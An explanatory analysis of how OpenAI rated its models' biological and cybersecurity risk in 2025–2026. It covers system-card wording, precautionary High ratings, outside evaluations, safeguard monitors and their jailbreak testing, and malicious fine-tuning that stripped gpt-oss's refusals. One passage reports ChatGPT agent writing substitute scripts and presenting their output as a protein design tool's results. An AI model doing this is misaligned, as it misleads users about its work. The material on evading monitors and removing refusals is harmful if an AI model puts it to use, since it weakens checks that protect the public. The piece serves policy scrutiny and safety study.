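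The format of the virology test also hid some of o3's progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI used an easier version, in which the model picks a single answer. On that version o3 scored 59%, the same as o1 in December. When the test's developer, SecureBio, required models to find all the correct statements, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Experts score about 22% on this harder version. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

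OpenAI gave the US and UK government AI institutes early access to o3 to test its biological capabilities, among other things. The card summarizes outside work on autonomy, deception and cybersecurity but includes no biology results from either institute.

### A forecast with no score and no date

"On the cusp" is a forecast attached to a rating of "not High". OpenAI did not specify which evaluations it meant, what scores would count as crossing the threshold, or how soon "the near future" was. When it repeated the sentence in April, the forecast period restarted. The forecast could have been shown to be wrong only if models never crossed the threshold or took years to do so.

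OpenAI could have made a forecast that readers could check, either by giving a probability and a date, as Anthropic had in 2024, or by naming a ProtocolQA score at which it would stop rating its models below High.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, made much the same complaint about the o3 card, that OpenAI did not explain how it had reached its conclusion or what results would change its mind. He thought the scores "seem to suggest that o3 does have dangerous bio capabilities". He overstated the results a little when he wrote that o3 matched or beat the experts on all three troubleshooting tests. On ProtocolQA, only one version beat even the median expert. But his weaker claim, that the results do not rule out dangerous capabilities, looks correct.

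Reed and colleagues compared the o3 card with reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using a checklist for reporting such tests that came out after all three. None of the companies stated concrete conditions under which it would give up its conclusions about a model's capabilities. OpenAI also reported some tests more fully than others. Its account of open-ended ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, compared with only 8 of 22 for its account of the long-form questions.

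OpenAI wrote in both cards that its test results were a lower bound on what a model could do, so the closer it believed its models were to the High threshold, the less able it was to say that they had not crossed it. If the threshold were 50 on some scale, for example, and better prompts or tools typically added five points, a model that scored 48 would be "on the cusp" by its test score but over the threshold in practice. Under a rule-out standard, being "on the cusp" would have been a reason to rate the models High. OpenAI treated it as a reason to prepare for a later model, which makes sense only if it was still waiting for positive evidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

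The forecast also had little effect under OpenAI's rules. In February, the 2023 restrictions still covered models that OpenAI expected to reach High, but the forecast was about unnamed future models, so OpenAI could release deep research. By April, o3 only needed to be below High, and OpenAI noted that it therefore did not have to write a Safeguards Report.

### The value of an early warning

The phrase "on the cusp" can be defended because a vague public warning is better than none. OpenAI warned governments and other companies almost five months before it rated a model High, when it could have kept repeating its 2024 denial until that day. It also urged them to prepare, for instance by strengthening physical security for dangerous materials. An exact score might have given false precision, since nobody knew which score on a troubleshooting test corresponds to a novice succeeding in a laboratory.

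OpenAI also acted on its warning by adding a monitor before it released o3, though its rules did not require one for a model below High. The monitor is a separate reasoning model that can block answers about biological and chemical weapons. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous answers and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. When OpenAI ran the monitor on these, the monitor missed four, a detection rate of 98.7%. The test did not cover attackers who change tactics after the monitor blocks them, and for those OpenAI relied on human reviewers. Because it tested only the safeguards, it is not evidence of how much o3 could help a novice.

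*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had commissioned, quoted the warning from the o3 card. According to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the report used it as an example of how evidence of risk had grown since the March draft. But the warning dates from February, as its opening words indicate, and OpenAI had made this old forecast look like new evidence by repeating it in a new card.

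The hedges also tended to disappear. Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* quotes a TIME passage describing AI as "on the cusp of letting novices create biological threats". "Letting" is a much stronger claim than the original "meaningfully help".

### June 2025: preparing before proof

OpenAI made the forecast firmer on June 18, writing in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level. This tied the forecast to a line of models but not to specific ones, and OpenAI gave Axios no exact timeframe.

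Heidecke said the worry was "novice uplift", meaning that the models could help people without expertise reproduce threats that experts already know well. He did not expect the models to invent new threats. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025), Fortune's report on the interview, described High as OpenAI's "highest risk tier", but the highest tier is Critical. It also described the novices as having no scientific background, whereas OpenAI's threshold assumes basic relevant training.

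In the June post, OpenAI said it would build safeguards without waiting for proof that a model needed them. It was planning laboratory studies in which novices would attempt harmless tasks similar to the dangerous ones, but it would add protections "now", before it had the results. It wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection was enough.

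For ordinary users, the models would refuse openly harmful requests and give only general answers to questions whose answers have both legitimate and dangerous uses, such as those about virology experiments. OpenAI would monitor all products using its most advanced models for suspicious activity, and could suspend accounts or, in the worst cases, contact the police. It paired biologists with specialists in breaking safeguards, since few people can both trick a model and tell whether its answer is dangerous. It had already introduced early versions of these measures with models such as o3, which it still rated below High, and used the experience to fix problems in its review process.

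OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and "can't definitively predict real-world misuse". It said they were designed to "estimate" when a model crosses into High, a more modest word than its cards had used. It cited this uncertainty, along with the stakes, as a reason to act early. In 2024, it had responded to the same kind of doubt by choosing a lower rating.

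OpenAI also gave up much of its 2024 argument about hands-on skill. In June it wrote that "wet lab troubleshooting guidance can be risky in the wrong hands", which is true only if such advice can partly make up for missing skill. It still counted access to laboratories and materials as a barrier, but not an "absolute" one.

A later forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, distinguishes arguing that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities from arguing that it is safe even if it has them. OpenAI was preparing to move from the first argument to the second, which depends far more on safeguards. Heidecke told Axios that even 99% accuracy would not be enough and that "we basically need, like, near perfection". The o3 monitor's 98.7% fell short of that standard, although the testers had deliberately chosen difficult conversations.

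Preparing early also made a High rating easier to adopt, because OpenAI would have done much of the work by the time it had to decide. In June it was willing to add safeguards before it had proof, but it had not yet raised a rating on that basis. It did so on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, which it described as a model "in the same family as OpenAI o3".

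## July and August 2025: High as a precaution, without definitive evidence

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which builds on deep research, on July 17, 2025. In the introduction to the agent's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, "activating the associated safeguards". It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help novices, the ability that defines High, and called its decision "a precautionary approach". This was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in biology.

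### What OpenAI decided and what it left open

"Treat this launch as High" describes a decision about safeguards, which the Safety Advisory Group had recommended. Outsiders can partly check that decision by looking at whether the safeguards exist and work. OpenAI did not write that the model is High, or that the model had reached or crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's only comment on whether the model had crossed the threshold was that it lacked definitive evidence. It could have written this whether it thought the chance was 10% or 80%. It also lacked definitive evidence about o3 in April but rated o3 below High, so the lack of such evidence can't explain why it treated the two models differently.

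OpenAI's reason, given later in the card, was that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor", OpenAI wrote, but together such steps "can move the model across" the threshold. This is a good argument against waiting for a big jump, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before could pass the threshold without noticing.

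The argument gives OpenAI a reason to start treating some model in the series as High, but it doesn't establish which model should be the first. It would have applied nearly as well to o3.

OpenAI also restated the threshold in terms that made it sound harder to reach. In the framework, a model meets the threshold if it can help novices create known threats. The card's introduction instead describes helping a novice to create "severe biological harm", and its section on safeguards describes helping novices to "acquire or create and deploy" known threats. Someone can create a dangerous agent without managing to harm anyone with it, so definitive evidence that a model helps with severe harm would be harder to get than definitive evidence that it helps with making the agent.

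### What outside experts found

The recurring proxy tests gave OpenAI little reason to change the rating. On virology troubleshooting, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. It had the best score yet on open-ended ProtocolQA, but was still below the median expert. The browsing version of o3 had narrowly beaten the median expert on that test in April, but its score fell below the median after OpenAI did more to remove answers that the model could have found online. The card in which OpenAI first applied the High level therefore also removed one of the results that had made o3 look close to High.

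The new evidence came mainly from people who used the model. Eight members of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. They found it better than o3 on tasks that gain a lot from finding and combining sources, and about as capable on tasks that gain little. They thought this gave it some qualitatively new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. It was also more accurate than earlier models at identifying how to cause the most harm with the least effort.

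SecureBio's question-and-answer tests were small. On its virology test, the agent correctly answered the 10 control questions, which o3 reliably gets right, and failed the 15 hard ones, which o3 usually fails. On two other tests, the product's behavior seemed to change while SecureBio was using it. The agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long series of searches, and it scored below o3.

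The clearest gain was on World-Class Biology, a set of very difficult questions written by experienced biologists. SecureBio picked 10 that depend on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the agent had only o3's 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more right about one time in 20. That suggests a real improvement, but SecureBio had deliberately picked questions that o3 usually gets wrong, which favored the agent.

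The agent had mixed results on longer tasks. It designed DNA fragments for a common assembly method almost perfectly. It partly succeeded at a simulated task about obtaining a pathogen, getting past an error that had stopped earlier models. But when it could not install a protein design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results, a fabrication that a novice might not notice.

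Two virologists from SecureBio also questioned the agent for about 10 hours. It cited sources more accurately than earlier models, making obscure publications easier to find, and could handle background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request.

OpenAI separately asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It performed about as well as a specialist on knowledge and troubleshooting questions, but was less reliable when it had to carry out tasks itself.

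These experts thought graduate students and researchers from other fields, who already have laboratory experience, would benefit most. A beginner would still need practical skill and judgment, and some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. But they thought the real threat would come from "a resourceful novice" who was willing to persist. The experts who assessed deep research in February had considered only the "average novice", and they did not expect deep research to fully enable such a person.

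Experts from Signature Science again tried to design new biological threats. They found that the model summarized the literature well but did not significantly help them design anything new, feasible and dangerous. OpenAI reported in the July card that the experts had rated no conversation Critical. In February it had reported that none reached High or Critical, so it is unclear whether any reached High in July.

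These assessments are a reasonable basis for precaution. They suggest that a version without safeguards would save a determined person a lot of work, but nobody had measured how much further a novice would get with it.

### The novice quiz and its p-values of 0.95 and 0.99

OpenAI did compare people with and without the agent, in a trial listed among its tests of safeguards. The participants were contractors with backgrounds in scientific or technical fields other than biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions, one on abrin (a plant poison) and one on anthrax. For one quiz they could use search engines and other resources but no language model, and for the other they could also use ChatGPT agent.

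| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, a size it had chosen in advance and called "large". It reported p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These high p-values mean that the measured effects were well below 0.6, not that the agent almost certainly made no difference.

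The averages and intervals in the table imply an effect, d, of about 0.26 standard deviations for abrin and about zero for anthrax. The test statistic is

z = (d − 0.6) / SE,

where SE, the standard error of d, is about 0.22. For abrin, z is about −1.6 and the p-value about 0.94, close to OpenAI's figure. If OpenAI had tested whether the agent helped with the abrin quiz at all, the same data would have given a p-value of about 0.1. The 95% interval for the difference in abrin scores runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

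OpenAI was therefore justified in writing that the agent "did not have a large effect" on the quiz scores. Its reasoning was better than in its GPT-4 study because this time it had specified the effect it wanted to rule out. But later in the card it wrote that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", which readers could easily take to mean no real benefit.

The trial also can't show whether the model meets the High threshold. Participants used a version with safeguards, and the threshold concerns what the model can do without them. Low scores could mean that the model had little useful information, or that it had a lot and the safeguards blocked it. OpenAI also assumed in its threat analysis that an attacker would need to use the model for weeks or months, far longer than an hour.

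### Safeguards that the rating activated

OpenAI implemented the refusal training, monitoring and account bans it had described in June. A two-stage monitor checks all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's use of external tools, and the final answer. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the content.

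OpenAI also offered to reward selected researchers for finding a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats the safeguards across many questions. It set up a team to fix such flaws quickly, and was planning a less restricted version for vetted users in biodefense and the life sciences. It relied on access controls and monitoring to protect the model against theft.

OpenAI also designed these measures to stop experts from getting help with known threats, even though giving such help would not make a model High under the 2025 framework.

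OpenAI's tests showed substantial but incomplete protection. On its own, the model responded safely to 88% of difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 97% of a sample resembling real use. For o4-mini, which OpenAI did not treat as High, the figures were 78% and 90.5%. The reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a set of hard cases, including some that had fooled an earlier version. Heidecke had told Axios a month earlier that even 99% would not be enough, although a monitor scores lower on hard cases than it would in ordinary use.

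Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI fixed them all. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, also spent 40 hours testing the agent and got past some of its defenses, but never all of them at once. It concluded that the agent resisted such attacks better than comparable models it had tested, but warned that monitoring could be a single point of failure. OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release, but considered the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it expected to notice publicly known attacks and ban people who tried them.

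### How others read the decision

*ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, described OpenAI's safeguards as "load-bearing" for the first time. OpenAI's argument for release no longer depended on the model lacking dangerous capabilities, a change the company had been preparing for in June. On this reading, the evidence about jailbreaks matters more than the missing evidence about novices, because if the safeguards hold, OpenAI doesn't need to know exactly what the model could do without them.

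The blogger doubted that they would hold against persistent users, and expected banned users to return with other accounts. OpenAI's single paragraph on protecting the model against theft left unclear whether the company thought it met its own High standard for security. The blogger still rated OpenAI's work about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than any other AI company's.

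The post also repeated the objection that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about their own specialties. If that objection is right, OpenAI applied the precaution at least one model late. The July card supports this criticism, since SecureBio found that o3 and the July model performed similarly on tasks that did not depend on search.

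The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, praised the decision. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* recommended that other developers copy OpenAI's willingness to act "even without definitive evidence of risk". Teran was careful at first to say that OpenAI believed there was *a risk* that the agent could help novices, but also described OpenAI as "classifying" the system as High, which suggests a finding about the model. The article left open practical questions such as how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how OpenAI would vet researchers for the less restricted version.

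Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on social media. He wrote that "the risk is very real" and that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Fortune). He agreed that OpenAI couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice.

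Barak also said that materials are less of an obstacle to making biological weapons than nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. Without safeguards, the agent could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to a specialist's. In 2024, OpenAI had emphasized the need for skill as a reason for reassurance.

Barak went further than the card on whether models only provide information people could find by searching. That idea "may have been true in 2024", Barak wrote, but was "definitely not true today". SecureBio's best evidence of improvement was that the agent searched better. This doesn't justify "definitely", though better searching can still be a serious advantage, since the experts thought it might reduce days of research to minutes.

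Fortune's report presented the precautionary rating as a finding about the model. Nolan explained that a High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices and enable them to create known threats. That is how the framework defines High, but OpenAI had not found that ChatGPT agent met the definition. The headline also mentioned an "ability to aid" bioweapon development, though the article later reported that OpenAI called its approach precautionary and lacked definitive evidence.

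OpenAI staff had encouraged this reading. Barak called the agent the first model that OpenAI had "classified" as High. Keren Gu, a safety researcher, used the same word and explained that OpenAI classifies a model as High if it could significantly lower barriers to misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". By Gu's definition, a model that OpenAI treats as High is High. This definition would have been a clear rule-out standard, but neither the framework nor the card includes it.

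### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had made a very similar decision two months earlier, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft and against misuse for making weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had begun preparing these protections before any of its models required them, much as OpenAI did that June.

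Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional", and said it had "not yet determined" whether the model had "definitively passed" the threshold. Like OpenAI, it used a form of the word "definitive" and did not say how likely it thought it was that the model had crossed the threshold. But its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, openly stated the standard in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". Under this standard, evidence that ruled out the risk would change the decision.

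Anthropic also said that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model had not met the threshold. OpenAI gave no such condition for ChatGPT agent. The distinction between meeting a threshold and acting as if a model had met it confused readers of both companies' announcements. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how Anthropic told the two apart.

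### GPT-5: the same formula for a different reason

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 7, 2025) repeats the July wording almost exactly. OpenAI wrote that it had decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's reasoning model, as High in biology and chemistry, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". It again said that it lacked definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach.

In the detailed section, OpenAI gave a different reason. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of being able to help novices in this way, which places it just below the threshold. It was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates" that might make it more capable. Its main concern was now a later version of GPT-5, whereas in July it had argued that small improvements might already have brought a model over the threshold.

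The results fit this more modest assessment. SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3. It scored 41.4% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 42.0% for o3, and 53.7% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 58.3%. Both models scored far above human experts, who got 22.6% on the virology test and 30.8% on the pathogen test. On World-Class Biology, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than o3, scoring 47.6% to o3's 44.1%. It also beat o3 by one point on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI ran itself.

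Keeping the safeguards on is sensible if an update could cross the threshold a few weeks later. It also saves OpenAI from switching them on and off as its estimates change. But it makes the rating less informative, because readers have to go to the detailed section to learn whether "treated as High" means that OpenAI suspects the model is dangerous or that it is preparing for the model's successor.

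### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI can't monitor or ban these users, or withdraw the models. It therefore had to consider what the models could do after an attacker modified them, as well as what they could do at release.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in biology or cybersecurity, even after OpenAI trained it to be dangerous. OpenAI did not say that it lacked definitive evidence, and it did not rate the model High as a precaution.

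Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this training at OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Their method, which they called malicious fine-tuning, relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

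OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. To make it better at biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and trained it on specialist questions, including several public test sets. Compared with experts, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

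After this training, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did well on the long-form questions about making a weapon, for which Wallace and colleagues give an expert baseline of about 20%. That baseline probably explains why OpenAI's earlier cards had singled out scores above 20%. The model still did worse than the experts at correcting laboratory procedures. Taking the most common of many answers did not raise its scores.

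SecureBio's results were closer. Averaged across four of its tests, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. After also considering longer tasks and manual testing, SecureBio judged gpt-oss to be below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

The same method did little to improve cybersecurity skills. The researchers trained a second version on 264 hacking puzzles, but it still performed worse than o3 and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

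Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the material on weapons that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some evidence suggests that leaving this material out mattered little. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that cut.

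OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open models in general more dangerous. It found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This became easier to support during the work, when two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out and raised the standard for comparison. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rival models in the same way, so it had probably underestimated their capabilities.

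### What METR could not find out

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and adopted nine of METR's 17. For example, it added the training on faulty procedures and corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had made models look more capable than they were.

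ProtocolQA was so important because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 hadn't beaten the expert baseline. METR therefore thought it might determine whether OpenAI rated a model High. One outside reviewer recommended dropping it from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, arguing that it gave "a unique safety signal" and that dropping it would leave a major gap. Keeping a relevant test is reasonable, but this one was also the main result supporting OpenAI's argument that o3 was below High. OpenAI gained a second such result with TroubleshootingBench, which it introduced with gpt-oss and on which o3 scored below the experts' 80th percentile.

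METR also asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. The mention of safeguards is odd, because the 2025 framework rates what a model can do without them. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. METR counted this recommendation as only partly addressed.

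### Did OpenAI apply one standard?

The case for rating gpt-oss below High rests largely on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally no more capable than o3. This shows that gpt-oss was below the threshold only if o3 was too, and OpenAI had never ruled out that o3 could help novices. It had found only that the evidence did not show that o3 had crossed the threshold.

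| | ChatGPT agent (July 17) | gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned (August 5) | gpt-5-thinking (August 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision in biology | Treated as High | Not High | Treated as High |
| SecureBio's comparison with o3 | Similar, but better when search helps | Less reliable and less thorough overall | Broadly similar |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | Below the median expert | Below the median expert | Below the median expert |
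| OpenAI's main reason | Small gains may add up | Weaker than o3, and poor at correcting procedures | Readiness for future updates |
| Can OpenAI monitor users? | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI would have had good reason to rate GPT-5 below High if it had applied the standard it used for gpt-oss, because GPT-5 was about as capable as o3 and also did worse than the median expert on ProtocolQA. Judging gpt-oss as it judged ChatGPT agent would have required OpenAI to ask whether small gains had already carried models of this kind over the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical "without any clear step change", but they treat this as a concern for the future.

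ChatGPT agent had new abilities that worried SecureBio, while gpt-oss was weaker overall and could not read images, which limits its use in a laboratory. These differences could justify a lower risk estimate for gpt-oss. They explain less about GPT-5, which OpenAI placed below the threshold.

The consequences of a High rating explain the pattern better. With ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI could add safeguards and release the product anyway. With gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers had shown that an attacker could remove the refusals, and the other safeguards would not work on someone else's computer, so a High rating would probably have meant not releasing the model at all.

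Precaution is justified when the probability of danger exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the harm from unneeded safeguards and L is the harm from a missed danger. If C is 1 and L is 19 for ChatGPT agent, the cutoff is 5%. If withholding gpt-oss unnecessarily would do 10 times as much harm, its cutoff rises to 10/29, or about 34%. But missing a danger is also worse with an open model, because OpenAI can't recall it after release. If L is also 10 times as large, the cutoff returns to 5%.

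The comparison with other open models is therefore important to OpenAI's defense. If attackers could already download a model nearly as good, releasing gpt-oss would add less danger, and L would be smaller. This is a reasonable argument for releasing the model, but it isn't evidence that the model is below High, because the framework measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021.

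All three decisions can be seen as consistent if OpenAI kept a rule-in standard for *finding* that a model is High, which none of the three met, and added a voluntary precaution for the two models it could monitor. On that reading, "precautionary High" depended partly on whether the precaution was practical for OpenAI, and OpenAI did not apply it to the one model it could never recall.

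## November 2025 to July 2026: the same sequence of phrases in cybersecurity

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI was treating its leading commercial models as High in biology but still rated them below High in cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 18, 2025) covers a programming model that can work on a single task for very long stretches. OpenAI called the model "very capable in the cybersecurity domain" but wrote that it did not reach High. The company expected models "to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future".

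The biology forecast of February 2025 had also referred to "current trends of rapidly increasing capability" and "the near future", and OpenAI again gave no score or date. "Very capable" is even vaguer than "on the cusp" because it doesn't indicate how far the model was from the threshold. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published a month later for GPT-5.2-Codex, repeats the rating and the forecast word for word.

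### Scores nearly tripled, but the rating did not change

In late 2025, OpenAI's cybersecurity scores rose sharply while its wording hardly changed, the reverse of what had happened in biology. One of its tests uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into deliberately flawed software and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on these in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also passed six of the eight attack scenarios that OpenAI ran on simulated networks, while GPT-5 had failed all four that it tried.

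OpenAI attributed much of the gain to "compaction", a technique that lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Hacking tasks produce a lot of text, so a model without compaction can fill its window before it finishes.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, found no such gain. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 of Irregular's 41 challenges, and GPT-5 had solved 29. Irregular concluded that the new model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and saw no sign that the model could automate whole operations.

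This supported OpenAI's rating, but Irregular did not have time to make full use of compaction, so it probably underestimated the model. The Safety Advisory Group seems to have been aware of the problem. It agreed that the model was not High but recommended harder tests, faster work on safeguards, and continued efforts to make sure outside testers could draw out a model's full abilities.

### Why OpenAI kept both models below High

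OpenAI's main reason was that the models were not consistent enough. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits (ways of using a software flaw to break in), automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid detection.

OpenAI tested discovery with capture-the-flag challenges, automation with the simulated networks, which it calls the Cyber Range, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a public test in which a model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications. It set a threshold for each test but did not publish the thresholds.

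Excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so missing even one threshold ruled the rating out, but reaching all three did not guarantee it.

Of the three, only CVE-Bench shows how reliable a model is, because its score is the average success rate on a single attempt. OpenAI counts a Cyber Range scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, and it scores the capture-the-flag challenges similarly, with 12 attempts. A model that succeeds in a scenario only 10% of the time has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of passing it.

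Consistency matters because a model that gets each step of an attack right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time, and errors can alert the people defending a network. OpenAI wrote that a pattern of even occasional mistakes was "incompatible with the type of scaled cyber operations" that define High.

But the framework's definition of High does not mention consistency. It also lets a model qualify in either of two ways, by automating whole operations or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, and OpenAI required all three skills for both. A criminal could make up for some of a model's inconsistency by checking its work and trying again. CVE-Bench also covers only web applications, and OpenAI acknowledged that this limits it as a measure of overall risk.

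OpenAI's cybersecurity results only partly meet Righetti's two conditions for trusting a failed test. The tests are easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks have no active defenders and fewer distractions than real ones. But GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 87% of its attempts on CVE-Bench, which is hard to call a clear failure.

OpenAI's December wording on cybersecurity was also less confident than its wording on AI self-improvement. It wrote that its tests allowed it to "rule this out" for High capability in self-improvement, but for cybersecurity it wrote only that the model "does not meet the level of consistency needed".

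In Irregular's tests, the average success rate on network attacks rose from 37% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 79% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The rate for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 41% to 80%, but the rate for evading detection rose only from 43% to 49%. Irregular had left out the easy challenges in December, which makes the increase more impressive, but it had also started using automatic compaction, which may have raised the scores.

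Some of the increase may therefore come from better testing. If so, the November scores, which were part of the case for the November rating, were too low. GPT-5.2-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer, multi-stage attacks, and that result was the best remaining outside evidence for a rating below High.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: "cannot rule out"

OpenAI first applied the High level in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the release as "the first launch we are treating as High capability in the Cybersecurity domain". OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold", but was "taking a precautionary approach because we cannot rule out the possibility" that the model reaches it.

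Most of this formula comes from the July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent. The phrase "cannot rule out" is new and makes a rule-out standard explicit. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan had used almost the same words about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

OpenAI also wrote that it could not rule out High because the model "meets the requirements of each of our canary thresholds". These thresholds are scores on three tests that serve as an early warning. The decision was easier to follow than the biology decisions, for which OpenAI had never said which results would lead it to treat a model as High. Readers still could not check it fully because they did not know the thresholds.

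| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov. 2025) | GPT-5.2-Codex (Dec. 2025) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb. 2026) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity decision | Not High | Not High | Treated as High | Treated as High |
| Capture the flag | 76%, below threshold | Better than any earlier model | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex, threshold met | Threshold met |
| CVE-Bench | Below threshold | 87%, below threshold | 90%, threshold met | Lower than GPT-5.3-Codex, threshold met |
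| Cyber Range (15 scenarios) | 9 passed | 8 passed | 12 passed | 11 passed |
| CyScenarioBench | Not reported | None solved | None solved | 5 of 11 solved |

GPT-5.3-Codex barely differed from the model before it on two of OpenAI's three tests. The capture-the-flag results were the same. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance.

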